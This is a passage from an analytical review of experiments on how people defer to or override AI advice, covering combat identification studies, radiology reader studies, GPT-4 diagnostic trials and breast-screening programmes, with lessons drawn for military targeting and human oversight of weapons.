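An experiment with random advice can show how much people defer, but not whether a competent aid would help them. When advice is random, the only way to score well is to ignore it. But suppose someone who is right 70% of the time gets advice that is right 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that she defers in 60% of disagreements. She ends up right 82% of the time. Deferring, which lowered the participants' scores, improves hers by 12 percentage points, and she would do better still if she always deferred. The experiment does show that a human check can fail to stop even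 worthless advice. That matters when a machine has broken down without anyone noticing, because an army may rely on the operator to catch the fault, and she can't do that if she defers to the machine.

The task probably produced more deference to the robot than most real tasks would. The mark had vanished, so people could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory, whereas an operator with a live video feed can zoom in or wait.

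In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who defers to advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, overconfidence and the source of the advice also affected how people responded to it.

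If the same curve holds among soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could be worse than no course, because it could move people from suspicion to misplaced trust. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't give anyone a course. They compared people who already differed in what they knew, and those people will have differed in other ways too. Members of the public also have little reason to trust their own ability to identify aircraft, whereas a trained observer has more expertise to weigh against the machine's answer.

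### From the screen to combat

Experiments on students and survey respondents can show how people combine advice with uncertain evidence, which doesn't require military training, but not how much evidence a soldier will need before calling a target an enemy. Gardony and colleagues think military training made their soldiers reluctant to answer "enemy", and students haven't had that training. But Kogler's soldiers had been trained too, and they fired on 46% of friends when they had no aid and were under an order to shoot threats on sight. The rules of engagement and the time available may matter more than whether the participants are soldiers.

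Fear is harder to reproduce. Greitzer (2009), writing on training for combat identification, lists stress, lack of sleep, emotion and the expectation of meeting an enemy among the main contributors to friendly fire. Bryant describes an attempt to test the effect of that expectation on 28 Canadian reservists patrolling a simulated village. When the instructions warned of a general threat, the reservists misidentified friends and neutral figures as hostile slightly more often but did not get significantly better at recognizing enemies. This marginal effect came from a written briefing alone. Real danger might have a much larger effect, or might make some people hesitate.

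Bryant's project planned to check its findings in the field but gave up because organizers of military exercises were reluctant to change their plans for an experiment. The most promising exercise, in Florida in 2008, offered no direct measure of the relevant decisions, and the forward air controllers, who make many of them, were helping to run it. Even a good field test would have covered only the late stages of a friendly-fire incident, since soldiers on a range don't have to wonder whether their map is wrong or another platoon has moved. Kogler quotes a description of misidentification as the "last link in a chain of mistakes" from *Who Goes There*, OTA's 1993 report to the US Congress on friendly fire. The report treats better communication and training as remedies alongside identification technology.

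Despite these differences, advice influenced people's decisions in all the experiments, including advice they had been told might be wrong. The results also suggest that advice has more influence when people can see less. Kogler's soldiers reported relying on the aid most when wearing the darkest goggles, Gardony and colleagues' soldiers were no longer cautious about distant figures, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who often deferred to the advice, no longer had anything to look at.

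Whether that habit is a fault depends on what the machine is sensing. Darkness doesn't weaken a transponder's reply, so a soldier who can barely see is right to give a "friend" reply more weight than what he sees. Software that classifies camera images may lose accuracy in the same fog as its operator. If it does, an operator who relies on it more as the image gets worse will defer to it most often when it is least accurate.

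## Reader studies of clinicians with and without algorithms

Radiologists face a problem much like the gunner's, and researchers have measured their performance far more thoroughly. A medical scan is a noisy image, most patients don't have the disease, and both kinds of error can do serious harm. A missed cancer may kill the patient, and a false alarm may lead to needless surgery on a healthy person. Later tests sometimes show whether the radiologist was right. Hospitals also keep the images, so many doctors can judge the same cases under different conditions.

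Medicine differs from combat in two ways that favour the human. Radiologists in the main experiment described below spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, whereas Turner's observers had about five seconds for each clip. Doctors also usually have the patient's history, while an operator may know nothing about a lorry except what is on the screen. Medical results are also weak evidence about decoys and camouflage, because diseases, unlike enemies, don't change their appearance to fool the software.

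### How a reader study works

In a reader study, clinicians judge stored cases with and without an algorithm's output, and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. Researchers can also run the algorithm alone on the same images, which takes almost no extra work and gives the machine-alone score that the launcher experiment lacked.

Clinicians who see a case twice may remember it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with it. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the average gap was about six days, and some second readings took place the same day as the first. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% with AI assistance, but the rise was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from seeing the cases again. Varying whether clinicians read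 with or without AI first is safer, because a gap doesn't remove the effects of practice.

The choice of cases also matters. Half of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammograms showed cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. *Man, Machine, or Both* points out that in studies of skin lesions, someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed the lesions. Such studies can't show whether a doctor would have noticed the lesions.

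The reference diagnosis may be uncertain. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill. Economists call this the selective labels problem. An army faces the same problem because it can inspect a vehicle it struck but seldom learns what was in the vehicles it let pass.

### Radiologists given predictions, histories, both or neither

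Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI, a research model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use patient histories.

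The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference diagnosis. A finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. For example, a radiologist who gave 30% to a finding that was present was off by 70 points. Their estimates imply these averages:

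| What the radiologist saw | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 22.6 |
| X-ray and AI | 22.9 |
| X-ray and history | 21.7 |
| X-ray, AI and history | 22.1 |

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' errors slightly but significantly. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference, although the AI separated patients with and without the findings better than 78% of the radiologists did. Most of the radiologists would have agreed with the panel more often if they had copied the AI. Seeing the AI's predictions did move their probabilities about 18% closer to its own.

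The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. They also did better with it when they would otherwise have been unsure, but worse when they would have been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent.

The AI's lead depends on whose judgement is treated as correct. If the average judgement of the other participants replaces the panel's, the AI beats only 43% of the radiologists. The specialists on the panel are probably better judges, and the participants may share habits that raise their scores when they are judged against one another. Still, a researcher who used the participants' average would have concluded that the AI was no better than a typical radiologist.

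The finding that AI gave no substantial average benefit is more robust. Across six alternative ways of scoring the answers, the AI's estimated effect ranged from reducing error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9 points. A pooled analysis of three-dimensional mammography, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, also found no significant improvement with AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

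### How radiologists weighed the AI

In two of the experiment's three designs, radiologists judged the same patient with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used these pairs to estimate how much weight they gave to each source:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading would give each a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading.

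Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a finding is present, and the AI then gives an output that is ten times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If this evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her probability to 91%. If she gives the AI's output a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to 65%. A separate study, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight when revising their beliefs.

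Underweighting cannot explain why the AI made some judgements worse. Someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough will change her decision only when she should, as Agarwal and colleagues prove for the case where d = 1. In the model that best fits their data, radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake is a general form of the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model.

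Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. A radiologist who treats that output as separate evidence would raise her estimate, because 30% is above average. But if she has already seen the faint shadow behind the AI's estimate and thinks the finding likely, 30% may be a reason to lower hers. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

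The way the AI scaled its probabilities may have contributed to the problem. In one part of the experiment, its predictions averaged about 31%, while the panel found the two conditions in only about 15% of cases. A prediction of 30% may therefore have been more a reason for reassurance than for concern. If so, engineers could fix part of the problem by recalibrating the output, which is easier than changing how radiologists think.

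### Assigning cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and the AI should mostly handle separate cases. For each level of AI output, they calculated whether the case should go to the AI, a radiologist alone or a radiologist using the AI, counting the radiologist's time as a cost of $10 per patient.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. But if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more of them should see the prediction, and the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone even if a miss cost $10,000. The advice to keep radiologists and the AI apart would therefore change if training could correct the radiologists' mistakes.

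The division of cases also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is half as bad, which corresponds to a w of 0.5 in the weighted error score for weapons. An army that thinks killing a lorry driver is worse than missing a launcher would need a w above 1, and so would divide the cases differently.

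Agarwal and Moehring returned to the design of such systems with Alexander Wolitzky in a 2025 paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Agarwal and colleagues cite it for the point that sorting the cases may change how difficult people expect them to be, a complication their own calculation leaves out. For example, a radiologist who knows that the AI has kept the obviously healthy patients may start to see disease more readily in the others.

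### Differences among readers

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same project. Across all conditions, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. When radiologists judged whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

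Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without the AI didn't reliably predict which of them benefited from it. A hospital would therefore find it hard to give the AI only to those it helps.

That last result contradicts the common view that the weakest readers gain most, and Yu and colleagues show how a study could find that pattern by mistake. Suppose a radiologist misreads several X-rays by chance without the AI. She will probably do better when she rereads them with the AI, even if it doesn't help. If a study uses the same cases to measure her skill and her improvement, she will look like a weak reader who gained a lot. When Yu and colleagues did this with their own data, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add roughly a third of a point of improvement. When they measured skill and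 improvement on separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

Knowing one's own accuracy may matter more than experience. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which found larger gains from AI among radiologists who judged their own accuracy better. An army choosing operators might therefore learn more by asking them to predict their own test scores than by counting their years of service.

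Experience seems to help when the machine is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale for rating suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

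| Experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, was more reassuring about the most experienced readers. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear 63% of the time without the AI but only 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers but stayed at 63% among the most experienced.

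Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the difference between the two studies may be chance. Readers may also find it easier to reject a mark on a particular artery, which they can inspect, than a rating of the whole image. If that is right, an operator would find it easier to verify a box drawn around a suspicious tube than the label "launcher, 0.7".

These results are compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that experience doesn't predict who benefits. Experienced readers may lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, so the net effect could be about the same as for novices.

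Clinicians' habits can also change after a hospital adopts the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that its alarms were usually right, or started checking less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but mortality is too crude a measure to show which explanation is correct.

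### Physicians with GPT-4

Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's probabilities without asking for them, but a doctor using a chatbot must decide what to ask and which details to include. She can therefore do worse than the chatbot alone, even if she would recognize a good answer.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored each part.

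Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, given a prompt that the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30) because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on the six cases.

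Some of this gap may come from the scoring. A model can list every relevant finding in seconds, while a physician with an hour for up to six cases has reason to leave some out. The final diagnosis, which is closer to target identification, was only part of the score. Physicians with GPT-4 were somewhat more likely to get it right, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors had also gathered and summarized the facts of each case beforehand, which is much of the work in a real clinic. Goh and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that a model should diagnose patients without physician oversight.

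The researchers suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, but they didn't test this. More than a third of those assigned to GPT-4 had used a language model once or never. If a physician leaves out a laboratory result, GPT-4's answer may be much worse than the one the researchers got. In that case, the machine she worked with was less than 92% accurate, and her low score is weak evidence of how she weighs its advice.

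The researchers saved the chat transcripts, which could help separate the two kinds of failure. If the right diagnosis never appeared in the chat, the physician didn't get the model's best answer. If it appeared and she wrote down something else, she made the mistake that Dzindolet called disuse. Another approach is to build the prompting into the tool. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial that built on Goh and colleagues' result, in which GPT-4 had standing instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. Any remaining gap with such a tool would be more likely to reflect the clinician's judgement.

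The same model did help physicians on a different task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians made patient management decisions, which often have no single right answer. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. This is evidence of augmentation only. The review warns that the two trials may have had different results because of the task, the scoring or the way people used the model. Both tested GPT-4 around the end of 2023, so neither shows how physicians would do with a more accurate model.

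Like the radiologists, an operator who sees a box on a screen can misjudge the algorithm's output but has little opportunity to prompt badly. An intelligence officer who asks a chatbot whether a building is a headquarters can do both.

### When clinicians beat the algorithm

The evidence is mixed on whether a doctor and an AI will catch each other's errors, which is the usual case for pairing them. Five radiology societies say in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies call this premise into question. It does hold in some studies. For example, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that clinicians with AI support diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than either the clinicians or the AI alone, according to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*.

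A later experiment on the same kind of task had a different result. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that 41 clinicians were 69% accurate alone and 80% accurate with an AI called PanDerm. Clinicians at every level of competence improved, and the least competent improved most. But PanDerm alone was 81% accurate, so clinicians using it about matched its accuracy but did not measurably improve on it.

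The difference may depend on how close the clinicians' unaided performance is to the machine's. PanDerm scored 12 points higher than the unaided clinicians. In Campagner and colleagues' collection, the three groups of clinicians who outperformed the AI when using it were already slightly more accurate than the AI without its help.

Clinicians can also do better than an algorithm on some cases even when they do worse overall. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. An army could use a machine's uncertainty to decide which objects a person should check, but this depends on the machine being uncertain about the objects it gets wrong, and enemies build decoys to make it confident in a wrong answer.

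Clinicians also benefit from having information that the software lacks, but in this experiment the advantage was small. Seeing the patient's history cut the radiologists' average error by about 4%. They might lose that advantage if developers could train the software on patient histories, which privacy rules currently make difficult.

Finally, clinicians can beat an algorithm that is often wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated AI was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms that followed the training set. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% and the moderately experienced on about 64%, so both groups would have done better by copying the AI. The very experienced readers were right on about 71%, a point better than the AI. At those rates, they beat the AI only if it is wrong more than 28% of the time. If it were wrong 10% of the time,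 they would be right about 79% of the time, 11 points worse than the AI alone, unless they learned to trust it more.

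## Algorithms in working screening programmes

In ordinary breast screening, about one woman in 200 turns out to have cancer, compared with half of the cases in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' reader study. Prospective studies, which test software on patients as they arrive, measure performance at the real base rate and with real consequences. Researchers can also track which of the women sent home later fall ill.

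Most of these studies compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. They usually lack a machine-alone arm because few programmes would let software alone decide which women to call back. A trial in Stockholm came closest to testing the machine by itself.

### ScreenTrustCAD

Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. At the Stockholm hospital, neither sees the other's answer. If either flags the images, two radiologists discuss them and decide whether to recall the woman for further scans.

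Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added a commercial AI as a third independent reader for 55,581 women. A flag from any of the three sent the case to discussion. Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out afterwards who would have gone forward under each combination of readers:

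| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

When AI alone did the first reading and radiologists discussed the cases it flagged, they found about as many cancers as two radiologists reading without AI, with roughly half the recalls. In weapons terms, the machine nominated targets and humans could veto them. The radiologists discussed all 3,162 cases that the AI flagged and dismissed 2,301 of them. If the hospital had recalled every woman the AI flagged, it would have recalled nearly twice as many as the two radiologists did.

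The veto also drew on the other readings. Subtracting the trial's totals from one another shows what happened to each kind of flag:

| Flagged by | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or both radiologists, but not the AI | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |
| The AI only | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |

A radiologist had also flagged 774 of the 861 women recalled in the AI-alone arrangement. When only the AI had flagged a case, the people discussing it knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss it. They may have dismissed too many of these cases, since about 22% of the women they recalled when only the AI had flagged them had cancer, compared with under 3% of those recalled when only radiologists had. But the 22% may be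 high because they recalled only the most obvious of the cases the AI flagged. Nobody biopsied the women they dismissed, so the trial can't yet show how many cancers were missed this way.

Adding a radiologist to the AI for the first reading found 15 more cancers and recalled 680 more women who didn't have cancer. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 45 times as bad as a needless recall, which is defensible when a recall leads mainly to worry and more scans. But the AI alone might have found some of those 15 cancers at a lower threshold. The trial used only one threshold, so it doesn't show that a radiologist and the AI together find more cancers than the AI alone would if it recalled as many women.

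Better software may also reduce what radiologists add. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI model on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. If this pattern holds generally, newer versions are getting better at detecting the cancers radiologists already find, but not the ones they miss.

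### MASAI and PRAIM

MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. One radiologist read those with a risk score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis covered 105,915 women, split almost equally between the groups.

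*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and a 44% reduction in reading work. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit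 but doesn't establish a reduction. Sensitivity (the hit rate) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of that rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply roughly 75 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the additional cancers would have caused symptoms before the next round, interval cancers should also have fallen by about 75. Many would presumably have been found later, and some might never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis). The European panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding those early probably helps, but longer follow-up would provide stronger evidence.

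The PRAIM study was larger but had a weaker design. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. The software tagged some examinations "normal" in the work list. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area.

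After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 when at least one radiologist used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment matters because some radiologists looked at the tag first, read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues' sensitivity checks support their correction, but a result that changes direction with the statistical model is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. Staff of Vara, which makes the software, took part in the research.

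PRAIM didn't measure the total time saved because the researchers couldn't time the control group. Radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others.

Both studies are good evidence of augmentation, and MASAI's is particularly strong. Neither has a machine-alone score, so neither can show complementarity.

### Deferral on past cases

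Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, compared all three arrangements using old mammograms. As in the deferral rule for the lorry, the algorithm decides the cases that score below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and a radiologist decides the rest. In their main example, the researchers used a separate set of cases to set the thresholds, so that 3% of cancers scored below the lower one and 2% of normal examinations scored above the upper one.

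They then tested the system on 82,851 examinations from two sites whose images they hadn't used to develop it:

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

Deferral raised sensitivity by 5.2 percentage points and specificity by 3 points compared with the algorithm alone. It also beat the radiologist on both measures, while correctly clearing 63% of examinations without a radiologist. This is complementarity, and it arose even though the algorithm was weaker than the radiologist overall. The algorithm was more accurate than the radiologists on the cases where it was confident, as the theory of deferral requires. A looser lower threshold and a stricter upper one cleared 74% of examinations but eliminated the gain in sensitivity over the radiologist.

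No radiologist worked with this system. For the cases in between, Leibig and colleagues used the decisions radiologists had made years earlier without AI. For the rest, they assumed that the radiologist would accept the algorithm's classification. A radiologist using the system might reject a correct warning, or read less carefully after learning that the algorithm had already removed the easy cases.

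The old cases also included only cancers that screening had found, so the study couldn't count a cancer that both radiologists missed as an error. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software in the British health service, followed women for 39 months. On this stricter test, the first radiologist's sensitivity was only 43.7%, and the AI's was 54.1%.

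Other deferral systems use the same idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes CoDoC, a 2023 system that uses confidence scores from a predictive AI to draw on the strengths of both the AI and the clinician. The study also built its own system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model was better at recognizing early scarring, so dividing the cases between them could improve accuracy. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, an algorithm diagnosed the pneumonia cases it was confident about, more than half of the test set, and a group of radiologists decided the rest. The combination was more accurate than either alone. These results are more encouraging than those of Shi and colleagues, perhaps because medical images include many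 easy cases that software can safely decide, while Shi and colleagues used only hard questions.

### Deferral with real patients

PRAIM put Leibig and colleagues' method into use, but radiologists kept the final decision. Its data therefore show how they overrode the software. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations "normal". Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. They recalled about 94 women without cancer for each cancer they found. Their median reading time for the tagged examinations was 16 seconds, so more careful reading might have found more cancers.

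Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after clearing an examination. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how often they were right to do so.

Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations the software tagged "normal". Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and the recall rate fell from 37.4 to 32.6 per 1,000. On these figures, human review of the confident "normal" cases added very few cancers and many unnecessary recalls. But this was another retrospective calculation, and it wouldn't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

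A Spanish trial with 31,301 women has since tested automatic clearance prospectively, using two strategies on the same women. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, mammograms that the AI rated low risk were counted as normal without a human reading, and radiologists with AI support read the rest, about a third. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second strategy found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. A looser criterion alone would usually lower that share, so the second strategy probably distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better. However, the trial did not compare it with the AI deciding every case.

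Prospective use has also shown that thresholds chosen on old data can perform differently in live use. In the British study, the mix of scores in live use differed from that in the old data, so the researchers would have to recalibrate. Dembrower and colleagues had chosen their threshold on old images to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but in live use the AI and one radiologist found 4% more. That error happened to be harmless, but if an army set its thresholds on test-range images, its software could clear or nominate far more vehicles than planned.

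### Second readings and irreversible acts

Armies could copy independent reading by having an operator record what she thinks a vehicle is before the software shows its label, and having a third person examine any disagreement. In PRAIM, the alert likewise came after the radiologist had committed to an answer, which should reduce automation bias. Independence is easy to lose, though. At Karolinska, another Stockholm hospital, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Independent reading also takes time. The median reading time for examinations that set off PRAIM's alert was 99 seconds. An analyst studying a building may have that long, but a gunner usually won't.

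Screening can safely let either reader flag a case because a flag only starts further checks. When the AI and one radiologist read the Stockholm mammograms, about 95% of the women flagged by at least one of them had no cancer diagnosis. Of the women both flagged, only 18% had a diagnosed cancer. The discussion then removed many of the false flags, and ultrasound, other scans and biopsies removed the rest. These tests provide new evidence, so they can catch mistakes that every reader of the same mammogram would make.

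A drone crew can sometimes do the equivalent of a follow-up test by flying round for another angle or switching sensors. If there is time for that, the army can set a low threshold for the first look, but it needs a different rule if the next step is to fire. Letting either the operator or the software authorize a strike would combine the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree would give each a veto, so they would miss more targets. The Stockholm figures don't show how well such a rule would work for weapons, because the radiologists set their criterion knowing that further tests would follow.

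Deferral applies only partly to military targeting, for a similar reason. The Spanish trial let software decide by itself that an examination needed no further action. The closest military equivalent is software that discards civilian lorries from a video feed and leaves the rest to an operator. If the software wrongly discards a launcher, the operator may still find it on a later pass, much as a later screening may find a missed tumour. But none of these programmes let software start a treatment by itself. Radiologists reviewed even the examinations that the software rated most suspicious, and doctors diagnosed cancer only after a biopsy.

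## Pooled experiments and records of real overrides

Few of the screening studies measured how well the AI did by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 papers described 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons.

### The average result

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

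g = (team's average score − comparison score) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much individual participants differ. The full formula also corrects for small samples. Suppose operators using a machine average 88% correct, the machine alone scores 90%, and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points. Then g is −0.25, meaning the team scores a quarter of a standard deviation below the machine.

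On average, the teams did better than the person alone (pooled g = 0.64, by convention a medium to large gain), which is called augmentation. They did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (pooled g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07, a small loss), so they did not achieve complementarity.

These numbers don't measure how many extra errors the teams made. If the operators in the example had differed by 2 points instead of 8, the same g would mean a loss of half a point.

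The supplement to the study also compares the teams with the AI alone. Here Vaccaro and colleagues found a pooled g of 0.30 in the teams' favour, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. That average depends heavily on the mix of experiments:

| Better alone | Comparisons | Team against person | Team against AI | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
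| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |

When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse by about half a standard deviation. When the person was better alone, the team outperformed either the person or the AI alone. An army considering removing its operators presumably believes the machine is already better than they are, so the first result is the relevant one.

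### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same procedure, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. These included judging whether hotel reviews were fake and classifying images of birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
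| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. They didn't test this, but the accuracies allow a rough check. Suppose the person's and the AI's errors were independent, and the team was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Then the bird teams chose correctly in about 86% of the cases where only one was right. The review teams did so in about 60%, and would have reached 69% by always siding with the AI.

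People seem to have chosen better in the bird task, and not only because they started with more right answers. One reason may be that people usually know whether they recognise a bird, while fake reviewers try to make their reviews look real. If so, an operator's overrides will be more useful for vehicles she knows well than for vehicles an enemy has disguised.

### How far the average applies

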